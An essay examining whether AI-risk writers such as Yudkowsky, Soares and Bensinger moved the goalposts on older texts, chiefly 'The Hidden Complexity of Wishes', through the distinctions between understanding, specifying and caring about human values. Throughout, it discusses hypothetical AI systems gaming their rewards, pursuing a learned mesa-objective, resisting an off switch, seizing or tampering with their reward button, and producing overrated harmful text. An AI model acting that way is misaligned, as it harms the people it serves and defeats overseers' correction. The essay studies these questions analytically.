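# How AI risk writers have reinterpreted their own pre-2020 texts

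## What it means for an author to reinterpret an old text

Since 2022, several writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have said that critics misread their older essays, books and theorems. One of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns against building AI smarter than people. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a parable about a wish-granting machine that gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. In May 2024 he added a note above the essay saying it was about how complex human values are, not about whether an AI could understand them. Critics saw the note as a retreat from his earlier position.

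Arguments like this one mix up what the author now claims to have meant, what the words meant on the page, and how people understood them at the time. An example helps to separate these. Suppose a woman sells her house and leaves the buyer a letter that says, "You will never get a gardener to look after this garden properly." A year later, the buyer hires a gardener who can say exactly what the buyer would want done with every bed and shrub. The buyer rings to tell her she was wrong. She answers that she never doubted a gardener could learn what the buyer wanted, and that she had meant the gardener wouldn't do it when the buyer wasn't watching.

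Her answer on the phone is a gloss, which is an author's later statement of what an earlier text meant. It is some evidence of what she meant, because nobody else could observe what she had in mind when she wrote. But she gives it after the gardener has turned up, when one meaning would make her right and the other wrong. The buyer also can't learn from her account of her own thoughts how a stranger would have understood the line.

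To judge a reinterpretation, a reader needs the plain text, meaning what the words say to a competent reader who knows their context but not the later dispute. The plain text settles what the author committed to, but it can't recover a thought the author left out or resolve an ambiguous line. Such a reader is also hard to find. In a review of Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an essay on what MIRI's writers used to claim, one reviewer argued that someone who first read Yudkowsky's old posts in 2024 knows them better than someone who read them in 2008 and has relied on memory since. That is probably true of the wording, but the 2024 reader already knows what the dispute is about.

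A contemporaneous reading is what readers took the text to mean when it appeared, as shown by their comments and replies from that time. If the buyer wrote back that same week that he had better draw up instructions for each bed, he took her to be worried about what gardeners know, and he was not yet trying to win an argument. He may still have misread her. Readers also disagree with one another. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay reasoned that a safe genie would have to understand the wisher's judgements at least as well as the wisher does, and that making one is probably much harder than it sounds. For this commenter, understanding was a large part of the difficulty. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another old discussion, one writer took Yudkowsky to believe nearly the reverse, that a superintelligent AI would understand perfectly well that its programmers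 had not wanted everybody on a dopamine drip, and would put them on one anyway.

Only records from the time count here as evidence of how readers understood a text, because readers misremember too. A reader's present recollection of an earlier understanding is itself a later interpretation. In January 2026, a commenter under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* corrected his own account of some exchanges he had had with people at MIRI around 2016 to 2018, after finding the old comments and realizing he had misremembered important details.

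### Four things a restatement can be

What the seller is doing on the phone depends mostly on the rest of her letter.

A later explanation clarifies an old text if the rest of that text shows that the author meant this all along. Careful writers need to clarify their work fairly often. Barnett had to do it for his essay criticizing MIRI. He added a note at the top saying that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AIs would fail to understand human values. A year later, he wrote that he had been careless with his language and restated his main point, helpfully warning that the new version was not identical to the old.

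Or she might say, "I thought no stranger could ever learn that garden. I was wrong about that. What worries me now is whether he'll bother." Here she admits that she has changed her mind, and her new worry may be a good one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes his own change in this way in *On being wrong about AI*. Once he saw the evidence that a revolution in generative AI was coming, he revised his view sharply and took a job at OpenAI, and he says that he did not invent convoluted reasons to dismiss the evidence. MIRI's reversal was bigger. By its own account, its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that making such an AI share human values would be a problem in its own right. So the people at the centre of these disputes can admit a large change of mind, though they may not do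 so every time.

Now suppose that she had spent three pages arguing that no outsider could learn what each bed needs, and says today that the letter was about diligence all along. She has changed her mind without admitting it. She need not be lying, because people forget what they used to think. One reviewer of Barnett's essay suspects that a whole community forgot in this way. In the reviewer's account, "we" believed in 2007 that nobody could safely get approximate human values into a convenient format, learned by 2023 that a language model could supply them, and then forgot having believed otherwise. The reviewer admits to probably having the same habit.

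The hardest restatement to judge is one that narrows an ambiguous claim. In this case, the letter contains only the one line. Looking after a garden properly takes both knowledge and effort, so the line covers both, and the seller now stands by only the part that the new gardener has not refuted. She isn't exactly misreporting her words, but the buyer was entitled to read the line as covering both, and one part has turned out to be false. There is little wrong with narrowing the claim if she admits this, but if she insists that the line only ever had one meaning, she is closer to the woman with the three pages.

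### What a charge of goalpost-moving must establish

In the strict sense used here, an author moves the goalposts by replacing a claim that evidence has undermined with a different one and presenting the new claim as the original. Snopes' *Logical fallacies and moving goalposts* uses a looser definition from the journalist Peter Stothard, who in 1990 described moving the goalposts as reworking the terms of a debate after it has started. That definition is too broad to use here because every clarification reworks the terms a little.

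Someone who accuses an author of swapping one claim for another must therefore show three things. First, the author made the earlier claim, in words that a competent reader would have taken that way. Second, there is evidence against the whole claim, since knowledge of one part of its subject is not enough to refute it. Third, the author is presenting a different claim as though it were the old one. A writer who openly says she has changed her position has done nothing underhand. The accuser does not have to show bad faith, because an author can believe everything she says and still have swapped the claims.

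In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a recent version of the goalpost-moving charge against Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They write that the two have responded to each awkward piece of evidence by arguing that their theories were compatible with it all along. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the pair reinterpret their past claims or the claims were always too vague to fail, and hold that the result is the same either way. That is a fair complaint about testability, but a charge of goalpost-moving depends on which explanation is true. If a claim is vague enough to fit any observation, no evidence can count against it, so its author had no reason to replace it. For any given sentence, a critic can therefore accuse its author of vagueness or of replacing one claim with another, but not both.

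### Understanding, specifying and caring

The seller's defence and several of the AI disputes depend on the difference between knowing what somebody wants and acting on it. An AI understands what people want if it can work out how they would judge an outcome. It cares about what people want, as these writers use the word, if those judgements guide its actions, whether or not it has feelings. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, illustrates the difference with human beings. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this does not turn them against contraception.

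Value specification, which MIRI also called value identification, is a third problem, between understanding and caring. If V(x) is the value people would assign to an outcome x, then specifying values means producing a function U, in a form a machine can use, that ranks outcomes as people would, so that U(x) is greater than U(y) whenever V(x) is greater than V(y). Yudkowsky's complexity of value thesis is that nobody can compress V into a short specification. For example, a homeowner might try a short specification by paying his gardener per barrowload of weeds. U then depends only on the number of barrowloads, while V also depends on whether the seedlings survive. A gardener who wants the money will dig up the seedlings to fill the barrow, even though he knows the homeowner will be furious.

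Barnett distinguishes specifying human values from understanding them, because an AI that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. Solving the specification problem would mean producing a function that anyone could use to find the value of any outcome. An AI that truthfully answered every question about the value of outcomes would come close to providing one, but its answers would not establish whether it would act on those values.

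*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer and inner alignment for systems that learn. Programmers choose a score, called the base objective, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. But the trained system may itself search for the actions that do best by some objective inside it, which no programmer wrote down. Inner alignment means closing the gap between this internal objective, called the mesa-objective, and the base objective.

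"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the inner gap with a maze in which every door happens to be red. This is the gap between the objective an agent is trained on and the one it learns. The base objective gives the agent 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, while a rival objective gives 1 for reaching anything red. Both give identical scores on the training mazes, so nobody can tell from the scores which one the agent has learned. If a later maze has blue doors and contains other objects that are red, the agent may still head for the doors, or it may navigate just as skillfully to the red objects. Similarly, suppose the buyer of a garden trains an apprentice by praising him for tidy beds, but always judges them from the kitchen window. The apprentice may learn to keep the beds tidy, or to keep tidy whatever is visible from the window.

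Usage has stayed fairly steady since. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) first defines inner alignment more plainly, as whether a system robustly pursues the objective it was given, and then turns to the 2019 definition. *Institutional AI* (2026) still explains inner alignment in terms of the mesa-objective.

"It understands but doesn't care" can describe two different failures. The man with the barrow doesn't care about seedlings because the buyer rewarded the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment. The apprentice doesn't care about the beds behind the shed because he learned the wrong lesson from a sound reward, which is a failure of inner alignment. An author who says "I always held that the AI would understand and not care" hasn't said which failure they meant. Barnett makes this point against MIRI. He reads the genie in its older writing as indifferent to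 what the wisher intended and too faithful to the goal it was given.

The terms are also newer than most of the disputed texts. Someone who says a 2007 essay is about inner alignment is describing it with a term from 2019. The description may still be accurate, because people were discussing something like the idea before it had its present name. Hubinger and colleagues say they hoped to replace an older label, "optimization daemons". According to MIRI, even "alignment" came into use more than a decade after the organisation took up the problem.

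### Why people went back to the old texts

Three people answer for most of MIRI's older claims. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts between 2006 and 2012 that led to LessWrong, the community site where much of this dispute takes place. Soares is MIRI's president and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. MIRI's *Team* page lists Rob Bensinger as working in communications.

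The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023 sent readers back to these writers' work. Both are large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous quantities of text, and both follow instructions written in ordinary sentences. Barnett recalls that around 2015, people who theorised about AI safety commonly expected designers to give a general AI one specific goal, which it would pursue to the letter, and expected some subtle flaw in that goal to lead to disaster. GPT-4 instead gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users intended, even when their literal words would have allowed something sillier. Critics asked whether MIRI's writers should now consider alignment easier than they had thought.

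Barnett sums up the reply, in what he calls a rough caricature, as "you misunderstood the argument", meaning that the difficulty had always been making an AI care about human values. He grants that MIRI never expected AIs to lack understanding. His complaint is about specification, which he says MIRI's writers also used to call hard and which GPT-4 has made look easier. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science, and he calls this an update to some of their models. He changed his mind about the order in which abilities would arrive, but did not concede that the argument for danger had failed.

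None of this shows that GPT-4 cares about human values, and Barnett does not argue that it does. A chatbot's good answers are evidence about whether it understands those values, and perhaps about whether people can specify them. How much the answers weaken the old case depends on how much it relied on claims about understanding and specification. According to Barnett, critics first cite the text about the mother in the burning building.

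## Yudkowsky's 2024 note on "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

Yudkowsky opens the 2007 essay by describing three kinds of genies: those a person can safely ask to do whatever he or she should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He then asks the reader to imagine being in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with an elderly mother inside and a device called an Outcome Pump in the reader's pocket.

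The Pump contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome you specify happens. It has no mind and can't break the laws of physics, and if you ask for something too improbable, it breaks down before it can happen. You can also make it favour some outcomes over others by giving each its own probability of a reset, using a rule Yudkowsky calls the future function. If an outcome x would ordinarily happen with probability p(x), and the Pump resets time after it with probability r(x), the chance of ending up with x is proportional to p(x) × (1 − r(x)). In Yudkowsky's example, the Pump has a 99% chance of resetting time if a fair coin lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails, so the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

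The Pump has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software, but it doesn't accept English. So you hold up a photograph of your mother, let the software pick out her body, and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body through the air, quickly away from the centre. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and every future function makes a reset almost certain if you press it. As you reach for the button, a burning beam flattens you.

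If you rule out explosions, your mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck instead. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to write wishes without loopholes. His draft forbids blowing up the building, crumbling its walls, and waiting for the fire to burn out so that a rescue worker can carry out the body. He compares this to programming a computer to do arithmetic by typing in one sum after another. Each patch records your judgment of one more way things could go, so the wish grows into a giant table of judgments.

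You also care about more than your mother's survival. You'd rather she wasn't burned or terrified. You would let the family dog die to save her, but what about a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue? Your brain can answer such questions, so some finite description must cover all the answers, but it could be very long. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all your criteria wouldn't need you to wish for anything.

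### The note and the 13,333 bits

In his May 2024 note, signed EY, Yudkowsky says that people are misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI once expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He calls this obviously false. He points out that the example isn't literally about an AI, and that he would have used an example with an AI if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. He says the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters to a larger argument about what people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

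Algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Yudkowsky claims that human values are more like the coin tosses than the zeros, though much less complex than the tosses.

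Yudkowsky had already given a fuller version in the comments by the end of April. There he supposes, for illustration, that human values take 13,333 bits to describe. He thinks the true figure is somewhere between a hundred and a billion bits, and that any figure in that range poses roughly the same problem. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 13,333 bits pick out one possibility from 2^13,333, a number about 4,000 digits long.

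These bits have to get into the system's preferences. Yudkowsky distinguishes preferences from beliefs, and compares this to the philosopher David Hume's distinction between "ought" and "is". A superintelligence will have the bits among its beliefs anyway, because it needs them to predict what people will say and do. Yudkowsky writes that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict people's opinions about the burning building, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

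He adds that the essay doesn't address how hard it would be to get the bits into the preferences. He wasn't trying to rule out that people could do it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

### How well the wording fits

The essay's wording supports Yudkowsky against the accusation that the note answers. The Pump can't misunderstand you, because it has no mind and you never gave it a sentence to misunderstand. It carries out the future function exactly as you entered it, but you entered distance when you wanted your mother alive. In an older LessWrong discussion of genies and computer science, a reader had already quoted the passage about the interface to show that Yudkowsky hadn't claimed it was easier to build a genie that does what you say than one that does what you mean. The original essay also uses the term "Kolmogorov complexity", so he didn't bring in algorithmic complexity afterwards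 to rescue it.

His argument from the choice of example is much weaker. People who write parables generally leave the real subject out of the story, and a good part of the essay is about genies rather than the Pump. Yudkowsky writes of "higher levels of genie intelligence", at which a genie would think of plans that no human would, just as no chimpanzee would think of a nuclear weapon. He says that a safe genie must share your values, and that once you have one you can "Just run the genie", a verb people use for programs. A mindless time machine has no intelligence to increase and no values to share with you. The Regret Button also looks much like an AI's off switch, since any system that scores terribly when you press the button will score better if something stops you.

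The Pump behaves more like a powerful AI than its rules require. One commenter objected that firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than gas mains throw them out, so p(x) is much larger for a rescue. The Pump would favour the explosion only if the future function gave distance enough extra weight to make up the difference. In Yudkowsky's example of a machine that dispenses money, $100 gets ten times the weight of $10. On that scale, throwing your mother ten times as far would offset only a tenfold lower probability. Other commenters replied that the Pump uses physical probabilities, which needn't match human expectations, and they never settled what would happen. But the story works best if you imagine something that maximizes a number, which is how Yudkowsky and his colleagues usually describe a superintelligence.

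Most people would read the essay as being about AI, and Yudkowsky half admits this in the note when he mentions the larger argument. But the genie passages don't support reading the essay as a claim that AIs won't understand us, because Yudkowsky says that a cleverer genie will find stranger ways to grant your wish. If ignorance were what made genies dangerous, a cleverer genie would be safer.

His remark about typing in the answers fits the text worst. In 2007 he wrote that you can't foresee which of your values will bear on a genie's plan, and that he feared the Wish Project was futile. Nothing in the essay suggests that anybody could write down a whole morality, though he could reply, perhaps rightly, that doing so isn't hopeless in the way that patching a wish is. The story shows a person failing again and again to tell a machine what she wants, so a reader who concluded that this part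 is hard had not misread it.

### What readers took from it

A LessWrong reviewer of Barnett's essay calls the note an implausible denial that "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is a parable about AI. The reviewer invokes the "death of the author", the critic Roland Barthes's idea that a writer's intentions don't settle what a text means, and complains that Yudkowsky and his defenders reject the AI reading when they should be offering a better one. If they are right, the reviewer says, a great many literate people misread the essay both in 2007 and recently, so the young Yudkowsky must have been a bad writer with bad readers. The reviewer describes this argument as mostly feelings, but also tells readers to look at the old comments, which anyone can do.

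In 2007 a commenter called Eric objected that people design technology to be usable, so nobody would end up with a device whose effects they couldn't foresee. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently powerful Pump could wish for a more powerful Pump, and so on, until the genie went from being weaker than you to being stronger and whatever had worked before stopped working. He could have told Eric that the essay wasn't about AI, but he gave the usual argument about self-improving AI, with the word "Pump" put in. Eric then clicked on Yudkowsky's name, found the website of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and wrote back that he now saw why Yudkowsky had begun his answer with "Unfortunately".

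Others treated genies and AI as interchangeable, writing of "genies or AGI's" and "genie/AI". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of what a human mind can.) One of them asked whether even a genie that shared all your criteria would be safe, since people's judgements tend to pick out good things from familiar options but may stop doing so when there are many more options, just as tastiness was a decent guide to healthy food until companies began engineering snacks. This reader plainly wasn't worried that the genie wouldn't know what people liked.

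The reviewer is right that early readers thought the essay was about AI. They disagreed much more about whether a genie's ignorance was part of the problem. Several thought it was, including the commenter who held that a safe genie must understand your judgements at least as well as you do. In the early 2010s, a newcomer called quinesie, who had found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, wrote that the Pump is dangerous because it can't understand what you really want, and compared it to an AI told to maximize paperclips. In another discussion, someone who evidently also took misunderstanding to be the worry about wishes dismissed it, arguing that an AI would need to be nearly human to misunderstand an order so badly.

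The longest argument about this under the essay came some years after 2007. A commenter, MugaSofer, said that the genie was a metaphor for superintelligence, so a genie "too dumb to model you well" didn't really come up. Another commenter, Jiro, replied that a superintelligent AI must then know that "make paperclips" means "make paperclips without killing anyone", so you need only tell it to do what you mean. Several people answered that this would achieve nothing unless someone had already programmed the AI to act on what it was told. One of them said that a superintelligent AI would understand your intentions perfectly but have no reason to care about them, and that to give it a reason you would need to turn the idea of "your intentions" into code. The same commenter treated writing that code as a serious difficulty. This argument is very close to what Yudkowsky says now, so he and his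 defenders didn't make up his reading after ChatGPT arrived.

In that thread, somebody proposed letting an AI quietly study the world by reading the internet, and only then asking it to adopt the goals its makers would most want it to have. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that can send requests to websites can already act on the world. He did not dispute the assumption that the AI would come to understand people, which fits his later account of his views.

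A remark by someone familiar with discussions inside MIRI fits less well. This person asked Jiro about his background because people there were debating who would believe that "no superintelligence could be dumb enough to misinterpret what we mean". The writer seemed to expect that good computer scientists would reject this belief once they thought about it properly. Perhaps "misinterpret" was used loosely to mean failing to do what we mean. But if people around MIRI used the word that loosely, they can hardly blame outsiders for thinking that misunderstanding was the problem.

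By 2023, people mostly read the essay as being about specification. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, released an animated version that September, and a catalogue entry describes it as showing why specifying our values to a powerful optimizer is far harder than it seems. In his note eight months later, Yudkowsky corrected people who thought that a superintelligence wouldn't understand us, but he did not address the larger number who thought the essay was about how hard it is to say what we want.

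These comments give some support to the reviewer's other argument, that someone who has read the old posts recently knows them better than someone relying on memory. One person insisted that the essay was about a genie bent on subverting your wishes and that it never explained how the Pump chose among outcomes, then reread it and took this back. Yudkowsky, in his own long reply, refers to the mother in the essay as a grandmother. Neither slip affects the argument, and he remembers the essay's structure well enough to defend it from the text. Still, these slips are a reason to check the wording before accepting anyone's summary, including Yudkowsky's.

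### Whether language models already grant wishes

Yudkowsky's long reply answered a commenter called cubefox, who had written that the essay had not aged well. Cubefox's example was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. If you ask it for something that text can provide, the model will try to give you what you want and not some grotesque loophole. It will do this for immoral requests as well, so it can carry out a wish as you intended without sharing your morality. If that is right, the essay's conclusion is too strong. Another commenter had made the same point without mentioning language models, by comparing the genie to a traveller who follows local customs he doesn't share.

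In his answer, Yudkowsky grants that language models can say whether you'd prefer your relative to be safely outside the building, and asks whether this shows that it is easy to get such preferences into a superintelligence. Cubefox and Barnett both objected that he had replaced their evidence with something weaker. They agreed that knowing what people want is different from being motivated to do it, but said that these models also carry out the instructions they understand. Their correction seems fair. Yudkowsky does mention later that people can get models to use their knowledge willingly, but he says it would be a mistake to conclude from this that alignment is easy. He leaves the reasons for another post.

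The writer Gwern gave a better reply by disputing how well the models followed instructions. Every week for about a year, he had asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme. The poems almost always rhymed, and when he complained, ChatGPT would correctly list the rhyming words and then rhyme again. An older, weaker model without the same training wrote an unrhymed poem on its first attempt, so the problem wasn't a lack of ability. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this. ChatGPT improved over 2024, and managed to avoid rhyme nearly half the time. Unwanted rhymes are far less serious than the exploding building in Yudkowsky's essay, but Gwern had shown that a system could identify what he wanted and still do something else. He also pointed out that these models belong with the genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent, which Yudkowsky had set apart in his opening lines. There is a separate dispute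 over how powerful a system must be before the essay's warnings apply.

Barnett returned to the subject after the note appeared, asking why anyone would bring up the complexity of human values unless it made them harder to put into an AI. He argued that if you had a function that solved the value specification problem, you could point the AI at it. The pointer would be short however complicated the function was, so most of the difficulty that came from complexity would be gone.

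Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to aim an AI at anything. He argued that a function has to exist somewhere in the physical world, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and that an AI that cared about the button might drug the person or build a robot to seize it. A commenter who agreed with him gave an analogy about growing meat in vats. Alice needs cells with about 500 particular gene variants. Bob gives her a program that scores any genome for this purpose, and says her target is now simple because she can refer to the program. But Alice could already refer to her target briefly, and she still has no way to get the variants into the cells.

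The best argument that complexity still matters is that if nobody can steer what an AI ends up valuing, its values are partly a matter of luck, and luck won't produce something complicated. Another commenter answered that luck won't produce something simple either. The chance of hitting one particular string of N bits at random is 1 in 2^N. At a hundred bits, the bottom of Yudkowsky's range, this is already about one in 10^30, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 13,333. Yudkowsky himself remarked that anything in the range is about the same problem. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the inability to steer, and the essay contains nothing about how training shapes an AI's values. A further commenter thought that people now have several plausible ways to use what a model has learned about human values to direct its behaviour, and that Alice's predicament was the one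 researchers faced when Yudkowsky wrote the essay. Neither side could demonstrate whether any of those methods would hold for a superintelligence.

Barnett said his point was about outer alignment. Yudkowsky objected that the term was an anachronism, and that he had never thought it marked a clean division. One observer in the thread suspected that Yudkowsky had spent so long answering bad arguments that he was mistaking Barnett's for one of them. The observer recalled that when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, people really were making bad arguments, such as proposing to make AI safe by having it track smiling faces or by giving it some elegant system of ethics.

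Yudkowsky stated the essay's purpose most plainly when he told Barnett that he was trying to illustrate how "putting crisp physical predicates on reality" fails to express what you want. A crisp physical predicate is a condition like distance from the centre of a building, and the essay is a very strong argument against proposals that rely on such conditions. This is easily the most faithful of his three descriptions of the essay, and it has little to do with the number of bits or with which part of a mind they must enter. Barnett said he didn't dispute it. He had used "outer alignment" to mean the difficulty of saying precisely what you want, which he believes language models have reduced.

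## Whether MIRI once said human values would be hard to specify

Barnett and Yudkowsky had been arguing for seven months before the note, since Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* in October 2023. Barnett cited the 2007 essay as evidence. Most of his other sources are papers, talks and reference pages that MIRI's writers produced between 2013 and 2017.

Barnett starts with two reasons somebody might not do what you want. You may have worded your instructions badly, or you may have worded them well but the person doesn't want to obey. He says nearly everything he found suggests that MIRI's writers expected both problems to be hard with an AI, so he rejects the idea that they only ever worried about obedience. He adds that GPT-4 has made the wording problem look easier than they had portrayed it, so they should probably be more hopeful about alignment.

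Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4 gave sensible answers about which outcomes are good, in a form people could check. He predicted that people would soon be able to ask a model that handles both images and text which outcomes are good, and use its answers as a value function. He called such a function adequate if it was about as good as human judgement, and said he might bet against anyone who doubted that one was coming.

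In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how anyone would use such a function, and Barnett accepted his sketch of a plan. An AI agent attempts many tasks, a language model grades the results, and training strengthens whatever earned good grades. Barnett gave this general strategy better than even odds of working to his satisfaction, assuming somebody also solved inner alignment and some other problems. Kokotajlo thought those problems were basically the whole alignment problem. He imagined the agent reading a paper that includes harmful text that the grader mistakenly gives a very high mark. An agent that has learned to want high marks will produce that text as soon as it knows about it.

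Barnett could lose that argument and still be right about the history. He needs only to show that MIRI's writers thought a usable value function would be hard to write down, that they thought this mattered, and that GPT-4 is evidence against their view.

### The wording of the documents

Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) opens with a mock proof that AI is harmless: an AI that doesn't understand the instruction "Be Friendly" is too dumb to hurt anyone, and one that does understand it is easy to make obey. Bensinger answers that the AI might be neither stupid nor malicious and still not care what you meant. Its programmers gave it a utility function when it was a "seed", an early program that would go on to improve itself, and it still acts on that function long after it has become smart enough to understand human values fully. The programmers also can't tell the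 seed to become friendly once it is clever enough, because somebody has to turn that sentence into code, and nothing in the machine already understands what they mean by it.

Bensinger's essay clearly does not predict that a superintelligence will fail to understand people. But the AI it describes cares a great deal about the function its programmers gave it, and the disaster happens because they couldn't write a better one. Barnett is right about that, and one commenter complained that this made the title pretty misleading.

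In his 2016 talk "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", Yudkowsky explains why we should expect alignment to be hard by telling a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function, which it then optimizes with terrible results. Barnett takes him to mean that value identification is one of the main reasons for the difficulty. This seems the natural interpretation, since in a fable about an AI that wouldn't adopt the goals people chose for it, the programmers would have chosen the right goals.

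Soares's 2016 paper on value learning supports both sides. He writes in the abstract that a machine might be intelligent enough to understand what its designers intended and still not act that way. But he also says that human preferences are complicated and often contradictory, and that safely extracting them from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Since such a model already represents the person's preferences, the difficulty Soares describes there is getting them out in a form that people can use, rather than a lack of understanding. Barnett says GPT-4 has made this easier. Soares could reply that his claim was about extracting them safely.

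Barnett's strongest evidence is a talk that Soares gave in 2017. It uses the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares treats Mickey's order as a computer program with an objective function, and calls the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he mentions is that the function leaves out other things that Mickey cares about. Later he says he thinks most of the critical work lies in two tasks. The first is designing a process that learns what people value, and the second is making sure that the part of the machine that chooses actions is "correctly hooked up" to the resulting function. He also warns that learning values raises basic difficulties that ordinary machine learning doesn't. The talk therefore gave listeners little reason to conclude that only the second task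 was hard.

One commenter wrote that nobody had called the bucket example an allegory at the time, and recalled MIRI's writers saying repeatedly that people didn't know how to direct a general AI to do simple, everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example, answered that this was definitely not what they had been thinking. He said they were struck by how hard it is to write a simple formal description of an optimizer that fills a bucket without serious side effects, and weren't wondering when a neural network might manage to fill one. He suspects they would still have used the story if AI systems had already been good at filling buckets. The commenter replied that Bensinger's answer mostly didn't address the point, which was about directing a general AI and not about neural networks or other software.

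Some of the talk fits Bensinger's account. Soares points out that a system trying to raise its expected score has a reason to stay switched on if it can see that being switched off would lower the score. This would be true even if Mickey had left nothing out. But Bensinger describes the example as a simple task that is hard to put into formal terms, which is a specification problem. He also told another reader that MIRI should, in retrospect, have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment.

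Barnett took his definition of value identification from Arbital, a website of reference articles on alignment. The article describes the problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and names complexity of value as a central difficulty. Bensinger objected that the article is a three-sentence stub, and that he couldn't tell whether the pinpointing was meant to happen in the agent's beliefs or its goals. He also searched MIRI's website for the phrase and found nothing.

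Barnett then cited a more detailed Arbital page on the problem of fully updated deference, which he assumes Yudkowsky wrote. The author wants a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns V, the value that people truly intend. A superintelligence would be very good at finding out the physical facts, so having this function "probably solves the whole problem". Instead of writing V out by hand, people could write a meta-utility function, ΔU, which works out V from all the available evidence. The shortest program for ΔU may well be much shorter than the shortest program for V, just as the instructions for surveying a coastline are shorter than the finished map. But the author says that, as of 2017, others had immediately rejected every formal proposal for ΔU.

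This passage is very hard to reconcile with the claim that specification was never important. It is less clear that GPT-4 supplies what the author wanted. Yudkowsky had long proposed that a superintelligence should ultimately aim at coherent extrapolated volition, which the page later mentions. This is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. If V means that, a chatbot with ordinary good sense doesn't provide it. Barnett considered this objection and answered that humanity doesn't need anything that ambitious to survive. He added that Yudkowsky has said he isn't talking about perfect alignment when he calls alignment lethally difficult.

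MIRI's 2017 technical agenda comes closest to describing what later happened. It gives the example of an AI that must cure cancer and does so by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. It says that writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. The agenda then suggests that people could build a system that learns values from examples, just as they can build one that learns to pick out cats in photographs, even though nobody can realistically program a rule for doing so.

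GPT-4 learned its sense of right and wrong from examples, so it doesn't contradict what MIRI's researchers said in the agenda about writing values out by hand. Barnett concludes that the complexity of value "pretty much just tells us" to have AIs learn values instead of coding them. MIRI's researchers had already drawn that conclusion by 2017. GPT-4 may have shown that learning values is easier than expected, but in the passage Barnett quotes, the researchers say only that it is possible. He needs Soares's paper and talk to show that they also expected it to be hard.

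Much of the dispute comes from the kind of machine these writers had in mind. Programmers write a function U, and the machine takes whatever actions maximize U. Because U both describes what people want and sets the AI's goals, writing the wrong U gives the AI the wrong goals. Yudkowsky can say these texts were about an AI's preferences, and Barnett can say they were about writing a function, but for such a machine these are the same step. One commenter described the old picture as an AI built from parts that know nothing of human values, which the AI learns only once it is running, too late for its builders to refer to what it has learned. GPT-4 can judge outcomes for anyone who asks, but its makers still have to find out what it or any other AI will pursue. Critics and authors are both reading this later distinction between what an AI can judge and what it will pursue back into most of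 the documents, although Soares's two arrows show that he had drawn it by 2017.

### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had not expected, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. He said that anyone who had concluded otherwise "by clever textual close reading" had made a mistake and should start again. He compared good predictions of human judgement to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Smoother bearings might be part of such a machine if anyone could build one, he argued, but they are no reason to become much more hopeful about building it.

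Barnett correctly objected that he had never accused anyone of thinking that a superintelligence wouldn't understand people. He guessed that Yudkowsky was responding to a composite of other people who had made worse arguments to him, and said he sympathized.

Yudkowsky also wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences, not predictions. He conceded that he and his colleagues hadn't spelled this out at every point, because they hadn't foreseen GPT-4. He wished somebody had archived their old conversations so he could show what he used to say.

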